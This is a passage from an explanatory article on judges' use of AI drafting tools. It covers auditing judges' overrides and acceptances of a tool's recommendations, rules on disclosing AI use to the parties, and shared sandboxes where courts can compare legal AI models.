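An audit of overrides also needs to include acceptances. In a hypothetical example, judges accept 900 of a tool's 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 100. Independent reviewers who don't know what the judges did examine all 100 overrides and a random sample of 100 acceptances.

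| | Reviewed | Tool was wrong | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 100 | 60 | 60 good overrides, 40 bad ones |
| Accepted | 100 | 4 | 36 wrong recommendations accepted |

Judges accepted 36 of the tool's about 96 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 37.5%. They rejected 40 of its about 904 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 4.4%. An audit of overrides alone would have missed the 36 mistakes that judges accepted.

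The over-reliance figure is very rough because the sample of 100 acceptances contained only four mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 60%. These 200 reviews would already take 140 hours if each took about 42 minutes of work in total, as the three-person reviews behind the Los Angeles answer key did. A court could save effort by reviewing more acceptances and only some of the overrides.

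Both methods need a right answer to compare with, so they suit citations, payment dates and statutory requirements, but not how much to believe a witness. A judge who catches every invented case may still let the draft choose which issues matter. The tests can therefore show that a judge checks the tool's work, but a court would need the comparisons described earlier, with and without a draft, to learn whether the draft also changes her decisions.

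### Whether to tell the parties

Current rules require little disclosure from judges. In England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document. If that wording is taken literally, a clerk who rewrites one sentence of a 2,000-word AI draft avoids the duty to disclose. CalMatters asked both courts whether plaintiffs knew that the courts were testing Learned Hand on their cases, and both refused to answer.

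Article 26 of the AI Act will go further by requiring anyone who uses a listed high-risk tool to help make decisions about people to tell those people that it is being used. The duty covers natural persons, so a court would have to tell the homeowner but perhaps not her insurance company.

The best practical reason for disclosure is that the parties can find mistakes. They know the file and have a strong incentive to read it, and the lawyers caught the errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings. Parties may also feel entitled to know what shaped a decision about their money or liberty.

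Judges don't usually reveal what a clerk's memo recommended, which is an argument against requiring them to disclose AI use. A losing party might also treat any mention of AI as grounds for appeal and demand the logs, which would use up court time and threaten the confidentiality of deliberation. A broad duty to disclose could also become meaningless. Google now often puts an AI-written answer above its search results, so even a routine search could trigger the duty, and almost every judgment might include the same sentence about AI assistance.

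Rules proposed for others in court are a useful comparison. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, issued its final report on AI in court documents. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*, the report rejected a general duty to declare AI use but recommended that witnesses declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Influence includes affecting which facts go into a statement, even if AI wrote none of the words. Experts would have to declare substantive use. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the council's remit did not cover judges' own use.

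Judges could use the same distinction between substance and form. A court wouldn't need to tell the parties that it used AI for proofreading. If a tool selected the evidence, proposed a finding or drafted the reasons, the court would tell them which tool it used and for what. A judge shouldn't have to declare, as a witness would, that AI had no influence, because courts buy these tools to help with substance.

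Showing the parties an AI tool's output would often be more useful than telling them that the tool exists. If the court sent both sides the AI timeline before the hearing, the homeowner could point out that the plumber's letter was missing. Sharing the timeline would reveal nothing about the judge's own thinking. It would be less useful for people without lawyers, who may not know which omissions matter, and would hardly help in default cases, where the defendant isn't there to check it.

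### A place to test the tools

Most judges can't run these tests alone. Ho and Martin propose a secure "playground" run by the judiciary, where judges and court staff could put the same question to several companies' models and inspect the sources and intermediate steps. It would start with public records. Courts would negotiate the contracts together, and chambers would meet regularly to share both failures and useful methods.

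They prefer this to a ban, which would leave judges less able to evaluate filings that litigants prepare with AI and might lead curious clerks to use AI on their personal phones. They also oppose relying only on the AI features in legal databases. When they asked for all federal crimes in the US Code, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and it invented 121. Ho's research group builds its own legal search tools, so courts have good reason to repeat such comparisons themselves.

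A vendor might also recognise judicial users and give them a cleaned-up version of its product. Ho and Martin compare this to Uber, which showed police regulators a simulated app full of cars that never arrived. They want contracts that limit a vendor's ability to treat judges differently.

The cost seems manageable. Stanford runs a similar playground on adapted free software, with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people, probably a dollar or two per person, though judges working through long case files might use much more. South Korea's Supreme Court is instead developing its own sentencing model, at a cost of more than $7 million.

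American courts already have a simpler testing environment, which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened in January 2025 with the Thomson Reuters Institute. It is a private cloud reserved for judges and court staff, according to NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). They can try prompts and work with documents there, and NCSC's *AI sandbox* describes its main tool as based on ChatGPT. Users who want to try commercial products may have to leave the secure cloud, and they get a notice when they do. A judge who tested the trampoline question there would therefore get only ChatGPT's answer, and would probably have to leave the secure cloud to find out that Google's model leaned toward the opposite answer.
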